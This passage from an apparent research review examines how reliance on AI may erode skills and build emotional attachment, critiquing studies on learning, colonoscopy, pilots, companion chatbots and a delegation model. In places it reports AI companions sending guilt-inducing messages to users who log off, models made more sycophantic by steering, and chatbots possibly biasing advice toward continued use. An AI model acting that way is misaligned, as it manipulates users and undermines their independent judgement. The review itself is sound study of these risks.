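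The AI group used a chatbot for about 15 minutes, which is too short a time for adults to forget fractions. The control group had just worked through 11 problems by hand and seen the solution to each one they got wrong, so part of the gap between the groups comes from practice that the AI group missed. The rest may come from lower motivation. Participants earned the same fee whatever they answered, so those who had got used to instant answers had little reason to keep trying.

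How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the larger fractions trial, participants who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the questions alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use, but they cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later.

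Programmers who learned something new at work showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 people two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. The chatbot group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, and it scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them.

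Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people worked. Four participants had the AI write all the code. They finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. They were the slowest group, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, at 24%. The groups were small, so these numbers are only suggestive.

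The pilot studies for this experiment may be better evidence of dependence than the quiz. In one, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. Like the METR developers who held tasks back, these participants avoided working without AI even when paid to do it.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which write and change code largely on their own, make programmers more productive but harm their understanding. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters of data from a commercial maths platform after ChatGPT's release and finds shorter study times and less learning. The study is observational and infers the effect by comparing problems that a chatbot could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

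Other trials found that AI helped people learn. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after they had read on their own, and some could use it freely. Tutoring improved learning and did not make the students read less carefully. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a trial with 274 people, who learned more maths with hints written by ChatGPT than with no help. Harm to learning appears mostly when people let AI do the part of the work they would have learned from.

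### Doctors and pilots who already had the skill

An expert with decades of practice has more to lose than a student, but may also forget more slowly. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

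The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that AI raised the rate by almost three points, although both rates were lower than before AI was introduced. If the doctors did lose skill, this would be the last step of the loop, in which AI looks better because unaided work has got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this also inflated the apparent benefit of AI in some earlier trials.

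But AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and no centres without AI for comparison. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also explain why the rate was below its old level even with the AI on.

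The doctors also kept practising without AI. They did at least 648 colonoscopies without it in the later period, compared with 795 before. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and it's hard to believe that they lost a fifth of their skill because of such a small drop in practice. If AI did cause the fall, lapses of attention seem a more likely explanation than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without AI. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that it will take more studies to confirm the effect.

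Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, although only two of them practised at least sometimes with all the automation off. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which a flight computer normally does for them. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a serious error. Seven missed the point for breaking off a landing by two nautical miles or more, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

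Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the results can't show how much skill they had lost. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, researchers trained pilots until they were proficient and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but had lost a good deal of their mental ones. This is worrying for users of language models, which take over mostly mental work.

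Supervising the machine may not be enough to prevent the loss of skill. Airlines expect pilots to follow what the flight computer does, which should keep their navigation skills fresh. But in a study by Casner and colleagues, the pilots whose thoughts wandered most from the flight also made the most navigation errors. The researchers think some pilots had got out of the habit of following along. A translator who approves the AI's drafts without really reading them would also get little practice.

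### A model with two endings

These studies are too short to show whether such losses level off or continue until a person can't do the work at all. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to answer this with a mathematical model. H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to the AI. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. Capability changes over time at the rate

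dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign describes learning, and α sets its speed. It includes the factor 1 − D because people learn only from tasks they do themselves. Learning is slow near H = 1, because an expert has little left to learn, and slow near H = 0, because people build new skills on old ones. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets someone with no skill left start learning again. The rest describes forgetting, at a speed set by β, which increases with the amount of skill people have to lose and the share of work they delegate.

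Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The γ term increases delegation when the AI is more capable than the person and decreases it when the AI is less capable. The δ term represents social pressure, which grows with D̄, the average delegation of everyone else. The factor D(1 − D) in both terms keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

If K is below 1, there are two stable states. People either have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0) or have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). The saddle between these states is a balance point from which a small push can send people toward either state.

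The saddle is easiest to find without social pressure (δ = 0) and with learning and forgetting at equal speeds (α = β). Delegation then stays constant only if the person is exactly as capable as the AI, so H = K. Capability stays constant at that point if

D/(1 − D) = (K + ε)(1 − K)/K

With ε = 0.01, delegation at the saddle is about 29% for an AI with K = 0.6 but about 9% for one with K = 0.9, so the range of safe delegation is smaller with a better AI.

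In one example, two translators use an AI with capability K = 0.9. The first has a capability of 0.95 and delegates 4% of her work. Because she is better than the AI and gets enough practice, her skill rises and she eventually stops delegating. The second has a capability of 0.8 and delegates 20%. She loses skill faster than she regains it, so she delegates more and more until she can do none of the work herself. Social pressure makes it harder for both to avoid dependence. If δ equals γ, the saddle moves to a capability of about 0.95 and a delegation of about 5%. Once K reaches 1, the independent state is no longer stable, and anyone who delegates at all eventually becomes fully dependent.

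The model has no stable state in between, so it rules out someone who hands over a third of her work for years and stays competent at the rest, though such people presumably exist.

### How permanent the loss would be

Park and colleagues' own equation doesn't support their argument that full dependence is practically irreversible and that a society which delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

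They reason that someone with no skill learns at the rate αε, so recovery should take about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. That would make sense if learning stayed as slow as it is at the start. But it speeds up, because each bit of regained skill makes the next bit easier to learn. If people stop delegating altogether, so that D = 0, the capability equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

and the time needed to climb from 0 to H is

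t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

By this formula, half recovery (H = 0.5) takes about 4.6/α. The paper's simulations use α = 0.05, which makes that about 92 time units, but its supplement gives 2,000. Another part of the paper gives 77.8, almost exactly the formula's result for someone who starts at 0.01 instead of 0. Even if ε were a hundred times smaller, half recovery would take only twice as long.

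Losing the skill is not much quicker than regaining it. With the simulations' baseline forgetting speed, β = 0.03, total delegation takes about 154 time units to reduce capability from 1 to 0.01. Park and colleagues also fitted the equation to school test scores and got much slower learning, with α = 0.013. If the time unit in that fit is a year, regaining half of full capability from zero would take about 350 years, but a decade of total delegation would reduce capability by only about 4%.

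The trap therefore persists mostly because people keep delegating. Suppose the translator has lost all her skill by relying on an AI with K = 0.9, and then stops using it. She regains half her skill after a time of 4.6/α. If she then starts using the AI again, even a little, it is still much better than she is, so she delegates more and loses what she had regained. Without social pressure, she has to stay away until her own capability passes 0.9, which takes about 6.7/α. Nothing stops her from leaving and relearning, but during all that time her work would be worse than what the AI could do for her.

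Actual recovery could be slower than in the equation, for example if the people who used to teach the skill have retired. It could be faster, since people often relearn a skill more quickly than they first learned it. None of the studies of students, programmers, doctors or pilots described above measured how long it takes to regain a skill.

### What the model's data can support

Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting in four fields from only one number each: 17% for students, 21% for endoscopists, 30% for the spatial memory of people who navigate by GPS, and 38% for pilots. A formula with one adjustable value can always match one number exactly, and they concede that this leaves no data to test the model.

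The numbers are also poor measures of forgetting. The 17% is an average over four exams, each taken right after its own practice session, but Park and colleagues treat it as a decline that built up over all four. They assume the endoscopists used AI continuously for 12 weeks, but those doctors worked without it almost half the time. For the pilots, 38% matches the six out of 16 who failed to fly the right heading. Park and colleagues count this as a 38% loss of capability because they assume, though nobody had checked, that nearly all the pilots would once have passed.

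Park and colleagues have more data for schools, with 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The capability equation fits these scores closely with three adjustable values. Separate straight lines for each country fit even more closely but need 30 values, so the equation does better on a measure that penalizes complexity. However, they had no figures for delegation and used internet adoption instead, and nearly all the scores date from before ChatGPT. Schools changed in many other ways over those two decades, and Park and colleagues accept that the fit can't establish a cause. The fit also leaves out the delegation equation, so it can't test whether there are two stable states.

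The paper claims that human capability collapses once K passes about 0.85. Average capability was above 0.8 for any K below 0.8, but it dropped to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.9. This threshold comes from simulations of 100 people with some random variation. In the equations, the independent state stays stable until K = 1.

The simulated people all began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks at first. In a system with two stable states, the starting point can decide the outcome. According to the paper's supplement, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1 if it starts at 0.95 and delegation starts at 2%. So the 0.85 threshold probably depends partly on where the simulation started. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, and it would be a mistake to use it as a safety limit for real AI systems.

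### Skills worth losing

Even if the loop works as Park and colleagues describe, some of the lost skills may not be worth keeping. Many adults have forgotten how to do long division and get by fine with a calculator. Park and colleagues agree that calculators are harmless, mainly because they replace so little. They estimate that calculators replace about 1% of mental tasks and that AI will replace 80% in 2030, though both figures are rough guesses.

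In a version of the model with two skills, a person who hands one to an AI and spends all the saved time on the other ends up slightly more capable overall. This lasts only until the AI is good at the second skill too, and then both decline. But these results measure only what the person can do without the AI. If the AI's work is better than the person's ever was, their clients may be better off, and the person may not mind losing the skills.

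Liu and colleagues reply that even if a machine can do fractions, children need to understand them before they can learn algebra. Shen and Tamkin make a related point about programmers, who have to understand code to notice when an AI gets it wrong. The people in their experiment who used AI did worst on questions that tested this ability. The need for such checking should shrink as AI makes fewer mistakes, but children will still need to understand fractions before they start algebra.

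An adult who already has a skill can ask how long it would take to relearn. If the translator could relearn drafting from a blank page in a month, she could let the skill fade and, if the AI ever disappeared, live on her savings while she relearned it. If it would take three years, she would do better to keep drafting some contracts herself.

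## Emotional attachment that grows while enjoyment falls

The translator might not want to leave even if she kept all her skills, because she had grown fond of the AI. There is some evidence that this kind of attachment can grow even as people enjoy the AI less.

### Attachment theory

John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, stress activates an innate system that makes a child seek out someone reliable. Psychologists later extended the theory to adults, and to bonds with pets, celebrities and objects. An attached person tries to stay close to the other, suffers when they are apart, turns to the other for comfort, and feels secure enough to explore the world because the other is there.

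De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that people show all four signs with AI companions, chatbots such as Replika that are built for lasting relationships. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked or talked to it every night before bed. In a survey by De Freitas and others, Replika users felt closer to their AI than to anyone except family. They also expected to mourn it more than any other technology on the list, though less than a pet. ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they were asked about. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the fourth sign, security, is tentative.

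An AI companion can also seem to need the user. People want to look after someone who appears distressed, and De Freitas thinks messages in which an AI sounds lonely or hurt can trigger the same response. Leaving then feels like abandoning someone, and some apps exploit this by sending guilt-inducing messages when a user tries to log off. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in interviews with 52 Chinese users who had emotional ties to an AI. Thirteen described social emotions towards it, such as guilt when they neglected it, and four comforted it or felt responsible for its moods. Far more, 33, described being upset when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory.

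### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but addiction researchers have found that one can change without the other. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence for a theory they first proposed in 1993, in which addiction increases wanting without increasing liking.

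The theory grew out of a result with rats that was surprising because most researchers in the 1980s thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments that removed almost all the dopamine from the parts of the brain involved in reward. The rats stopped eating and pursued no other reward, but they still showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder but didn't seem to enjoy it more. In some people, repeated drug use makes this system overreact to reminders of the drug, so they want the drug more even if they like it the same or less.

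An older theory holds that people keep taking a drug mainly to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that this is often part of the reason, but point out that many people relapse months after withdrawal ends. Someone trying to give up an AI can wait for the sadness to pass if that is all that makes quitting hard. But if they have the kind of strong want that Robinson and Berridge describe, a notification might bring it back months later.

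Either way, someone's price of leaving can rise while their enjoyment falls. Suppose that over another year, the value the translator gets from her attachment falls from 10 points to 6, but leaving the AI would now cause her 8 points of sadness. Her attachment then adds 14 points to her price instead of 10, although she enjoys the AI less. Wanting could raise her price further, because a strong urge to open the app might make her overestimate how much she would miss it.

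### A trial with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendly AI makes how much people like it diverge from how much they want it. They ran two randomized trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

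All of them talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, which the researchers modified so that they could adjust its warmth. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each with two replies to the same message. One reply was relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated feelings or talk about itself, and the other was formal and impersonal. They adjusted the vector, v, until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. A single number, λ, then sets the strength:

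steered activations = ordinary activations + λv

The trials used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive values make the AI warm, negative values make it cold, and zero leaves it unchanged. The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can persuade a model to drop such instructions. In a test with simulated requests to change style, models that relied on instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved less than a quarter of a point.

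Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or British policy, and to talk to an AI either with or without summaries of their earlier conversations. The table shows how ratings of the warm AI differed from ratings of the cold one in the four-week trial.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm AI compared with cold AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
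| Helpful | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People found the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and a little faster with a warmer AI. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood, especially by the warm AI. Kirk and colleagues see this as the worrying part. Excitement also fades in a good marriage, but the couple usually come to understand each other better.

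At the end of the trial, the researchers announced that they would shut down the servers. Participants could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to their AI, and 44% stayed, even though it took extra time and earned them nothing.

Using the warm AI for four weeks did not improve people's mental health more than using the cold one. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, which covers depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and 0.04 for social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others. Both confidence intervals included zero and were narrow enough to make a large benefit unlikely. People did feel slightly better immediately after talking to the warm AI, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

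### The people who wanted more and liked less

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed over the month. They treated engagement and likeability as measures of liking, and separation distress as a measure of wanting.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23% in the top right as showing signs of developing dependence. That figure covers everyone in the four-week trial, including people who had the cold AI, so the effect of warmth is the difference between the groups. For every 23 people who had the warm AI instead of the cold one, one extra person fell into this category. That is a rise of about 4 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 25%, working backwards from the published odds ratio. About one person in five showed the pattern even with the cold AI, which was designed to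 avoid a relationship.

The effect was larger when people also discussed emotional topics. One extra person fell into the category for every 11 who discussed such topics with a warm AI, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. This result is also statistically stronger. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only for an increase. For warmth alone the p-value was 0.025, which a two-sided test would roughly double to 0.05, the usual limit for significance. For warmth and emotional topics together it was 0.002, which would stay well below that limit even if doubled.

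The table also gives little reason to think that rising wanting went with falling liking. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If these changes were independent, about 28% of participants (0.68 × 0.41) would show both, but only 23% did. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, as they do in ordinary life. The classification depends only on the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as someone who became bored.

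Separation distress is not quite what Robinson and Berridge mean by wanting, either. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", but someone can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling any urge to go back. The sadness also rose mostly in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. Participants may have already been attached and noticed it only when they had to part, rather than growing more attached all month. The question about future companionship is closer to wanting, and the warm AI did have an effect of about 6 points on that measure.

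Enjoyment fell only a little. Ratings of how engaging people found the warm AI fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19 points per session, so slightly more than half of the narrowing between the two came from people getting used to the cold AI and finding it more engaging.

The goodbyes are hard to interpret too. The rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly on average between warm and cold AI, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some participants may have been polite or curious. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in the month-long trial as in the single-session trial, which would put the single-session rate at about 28%. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, and those willing to commit to a month of conversations may have been keener on AI from the start.

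The same problem affects a comparison of mental health between the trials. People who discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health afterward than people who had one session, while those who discussed their feelings had about the same emotional health as the one-session group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with AI may take time away from something more useful. That is possible, but the two groups may also have differed for other reasons, since it would be surprising if arguing about policy with a chatbot improved people's mental health. Within the main trial, which assigned people randomly, those assigned to emotional talk did slightly worse than those assigned to political talk, by 0.06 standard deviations.

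It is also uncertain whether warmth itself caused the attachment. Increasing λ made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy test score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Participants may have become attached partly because the AI agreed with them. This would fit the survey by Milton and colleagues, in which young adults who felt dependent said that validation from the chatbot had increased their use.

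These effects are modest, but they came from at most three and a half hours of conversation with a model much weaker than current chatbots. A committed user of a companion AI might spend that long talking to it in a weekend. A four-week trial can't show whether the effects would keep growing over a year or level off.

### Why more warmth was not always better

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where people also found the AI less engaging. The model's replies stayed coherent at λ = 1, so a drop in quality probably doesn't explain the result. Most addictive drugs differ in that a larger dose generally creates more dependence. Kirk and colleagues compare their result to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that talks about its childhood or declares strong feelings after two conversations may put people off in a similar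 way.

Commercial chatbots seem to be approaching the level of relationship-seeking that produced the most attachment. The researchers had an AI grade the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28. The trial tested only five settings, so it can't show exactly where attachment peaks, but it suggests how companies might drift towards that level. Companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and a warm AI has its biggest advantage in the first conversation.

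Memory made little difference, although people noticed it. They rated the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without. Memory had no effect on how much they enjoyed the conversations or on their mental health, and it made them only slightly more inclined to see the AI as a friend. One possible reason is that people mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose AI had no summaries, those with a warm version rated its memory 13 points higher. A month of short conversations also leaves little to remember, so the result is weak evidence about people who have confided in the same AI for years.

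### A month with ChatGPT

Before the main trial, a third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

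On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so these changes might have had another cause, such as the time of year. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than people who started with similar scores but talked to it less. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

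People randomly assigned to personal topics became less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance by almost 9 points out of 100 compared with policy debates. The two results may not conflict, because Kirk and colleagues partly measured whether people used what the AI told them or acted on its advice, and someone who has discussed their marriage has more advice to act on than someone who has debated transport policy. Fang and colleagues instead measured craving, which means distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

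*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same 981 people. The researchers had asked them at the start and the end whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

| Assigned topics | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
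| Impersonal | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |

Shi and colleagues argue that people often discover emotional support from AI by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are with a colleague, and gets a kind reply. This goes better than they expected, so next time they go to the AI first. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes the same choice easier later and the alternatives harder. They expect the effect to be stronger with an AI than between two people, because an AI is always available, while a friend may be asleep or in a bad mood.

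The group assigned impersonal topics also used ChatGPT for a month but barely changed their minds, so the shift seems to come from what people talked about. A simple before-and-after comparison couldn't have shown this. The result supports the first half of the argument, that trying AI support makes people more willing to use it again. Supporting the second half, that going back to friends becomes harder, would require evidence that friendships weaken or that people lose the habit of confiding in friends. Stated preferences can't show either, as Shi and colleagues partly acknowledge when they warn that such answers may not match behaviour.

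The group with personal topics also scored lower on emotional dependence than the open-ended group, even though its preference for AI rose more. People can evidently come to prefer an AI for some conversations without craving it. They may have learned that the AI is better at these conversations than they thought, which could be a good reason to use it.

### What people do when they can stop

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is one of the few studies to check whether participants keep using the AI once nobody pays them to. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.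 The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by the end.

Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 people in the Replika group (22%) said they had carried on using it, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%) who had carried on playing. At that point, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that a few weeks with a companion will hook most people. But the study was small, its participants had not chosen Replika, and the word games used for comparison may be unusually habit-forming. Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority. Participants who wanted more social connection at the start saw Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported bigger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. However, participants with poor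 mental health, low self-esteem or high loneliness did not report bigger effects than the rest.

Many people who choose an AI companion later stop using it, though they might be expected to find stopping harder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of the 439 (108 people) no longer used chatbots at all. The true share could be higher or lower because most of the original users did not answer the second survey. The study also found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because those users spent less time with other people.

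### Why some studies find that AI relieves loneliness

In experiments by De Freitas and others, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. In a week-long version, participants got some relief each day, but it did not build up. De Freitas also describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

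*CoMPASS* (2026), by contrast, cites several studies in which people who use AI for companionship are lonelier on average. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier work on a vicious circle, in which people turn to an AI because they are lonely and then lose touch with others, which makes them lonelier.

All of these results could be true of the same person. Imagine a man who moves to a new city and talks to an AI every evening. If researchers ask how lonely he feels before and after a conversation, they will find that the conversation helped. If they compare him with people who don't use AI companions, he will look lonelier, because he started using one out of loneliness. If they compare him with a similar man who spends his evenings on crosswords, they may find no difference after three weeks. Only a study that followed him for a year or more, alongside a comparable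 group without AI, could show whether he stopped looking for friends. De Freitas points out that the existing long studies lack such a group.

What the AI is compared with matters as much as how long the study lasts. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit from a warm AI compared with a cold one, but both may have helped a little. Guingrich and Graziano compared an AI with word games, which might also cheer people up. Neither result contradicts the finding that a lonely person feels better for a while after a conversation.

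### How researchers measure attachment

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Some adapt questionnaires about human relationships, and others borrow signs of addiction. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists attachment separately from three such signs: having one's thoughts dominated by the AI, needing more and more of it, and feeling bad without it. Two scales can produce different results for the same people. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and others in which people who used chatbots for emotional support became more attached to them but not more dependent.

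Chen and colleagues built a new scale from their interviews and tested it on 673 Chinese users. It has four parts: a feeling that the bond is real, anxiety about losing the AI, confiding in it, and romance. Among those with an emotional bond, higher scores were associated both with anxiety about the relationship (a correlation of 0.54) and with saying that the AI made their lives better (0.53). The score correlated only weakly with the time people spent with the AI each day (0.27). Hours of use are therefore a poor guide to attachment, and a high score doesn't show whether the relationship is good for someone.

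Questionnaires also depend on people knowing and admitting how attached they are. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for signs of emotional overreliance in 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance that is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. It found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. The first figure looks more alarming than it is, because a single sign was enough for a conversation to count. The second is probably too low, because a transcript won't show that someone has stopped seeing friends unless they mention it.

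None of these measures shows whether people are attached to one particular AI or to having an AI to talk to, but two studies offer some evidence. Hwang and colleagues asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a plain, unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw it differently from their own companion, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. Fang and colleagues likewise found that people who had used companion apps before became more dependent on ChatGPT. Attached users may therefore find it easier to switch to another AI than to give up AI altogether, although neither study asked anyone to stop using a companion they already had.

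## Influence on the judgement a person would use to leave

How much it would take to get a person to leave an AI depends on their own estimates, which the AI may have influenced. This influence can be self-reinforcing, because the more a person relies on the AI, the more it shapes their opinions, including their opinion of whether they rely on it too much.

Nobody has to plan this influence. Suppose the translator's AI keeps telling her that she is wise to check her emails with it before sending them. She checks more of them, and after a year the emails she used to write alone seem careless to her. If she then asks herself whether she could stop, she judges her unaided work by a standard she picked up from the AI.

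### Asking the AI about the AI

She could also ask the AI whether to spend a month without it. It might sensibly suggest that she try a week first and compare the results. But it might instead give a biased answer, such as that she would fall behind, and she could easily mistake this for good advice.

None of the studies described here put that question to a chatbot. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested 11 models on 100 questions about what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what company to start, and had them rank five recommendations for each. An AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists and averaged position 1.23 in those lists, so it usually came first.

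That might be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list. So the researchers also asked the models to estimate salaries and compared the estimates with US government records. When they changed only the job title to an AI-related one, the estimates rose by about 10%. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than closely matched jobs. The models evidently overrate AI as a field, but this doesn't show that they exaggerate their own usefulness or discourage people from leaving.

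Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is another possible source of bias. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* found that emotional context strengthens sycophancy, so someone who is upset at the thought of losing an AI may get especially unbalanced advice. Sycophancy reinforces whatever the user already leans towards, so it doesn't always favour staying. If the translator were determined to quit, a sycophantic AI would presumably tell her that quitting was brave. But most people who ask an AI for advice about leaving it are probably still fairly happy with it, so sycophancy would probably encourage them to stay.

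### Beliefs that change a little at a time

Most influence is less direct. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations this person accepts and keep offering them, until other explanations become hard to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate. They also note that changing someone's views isn't harmful in itself, because people often ask for advice in order to change their minds.

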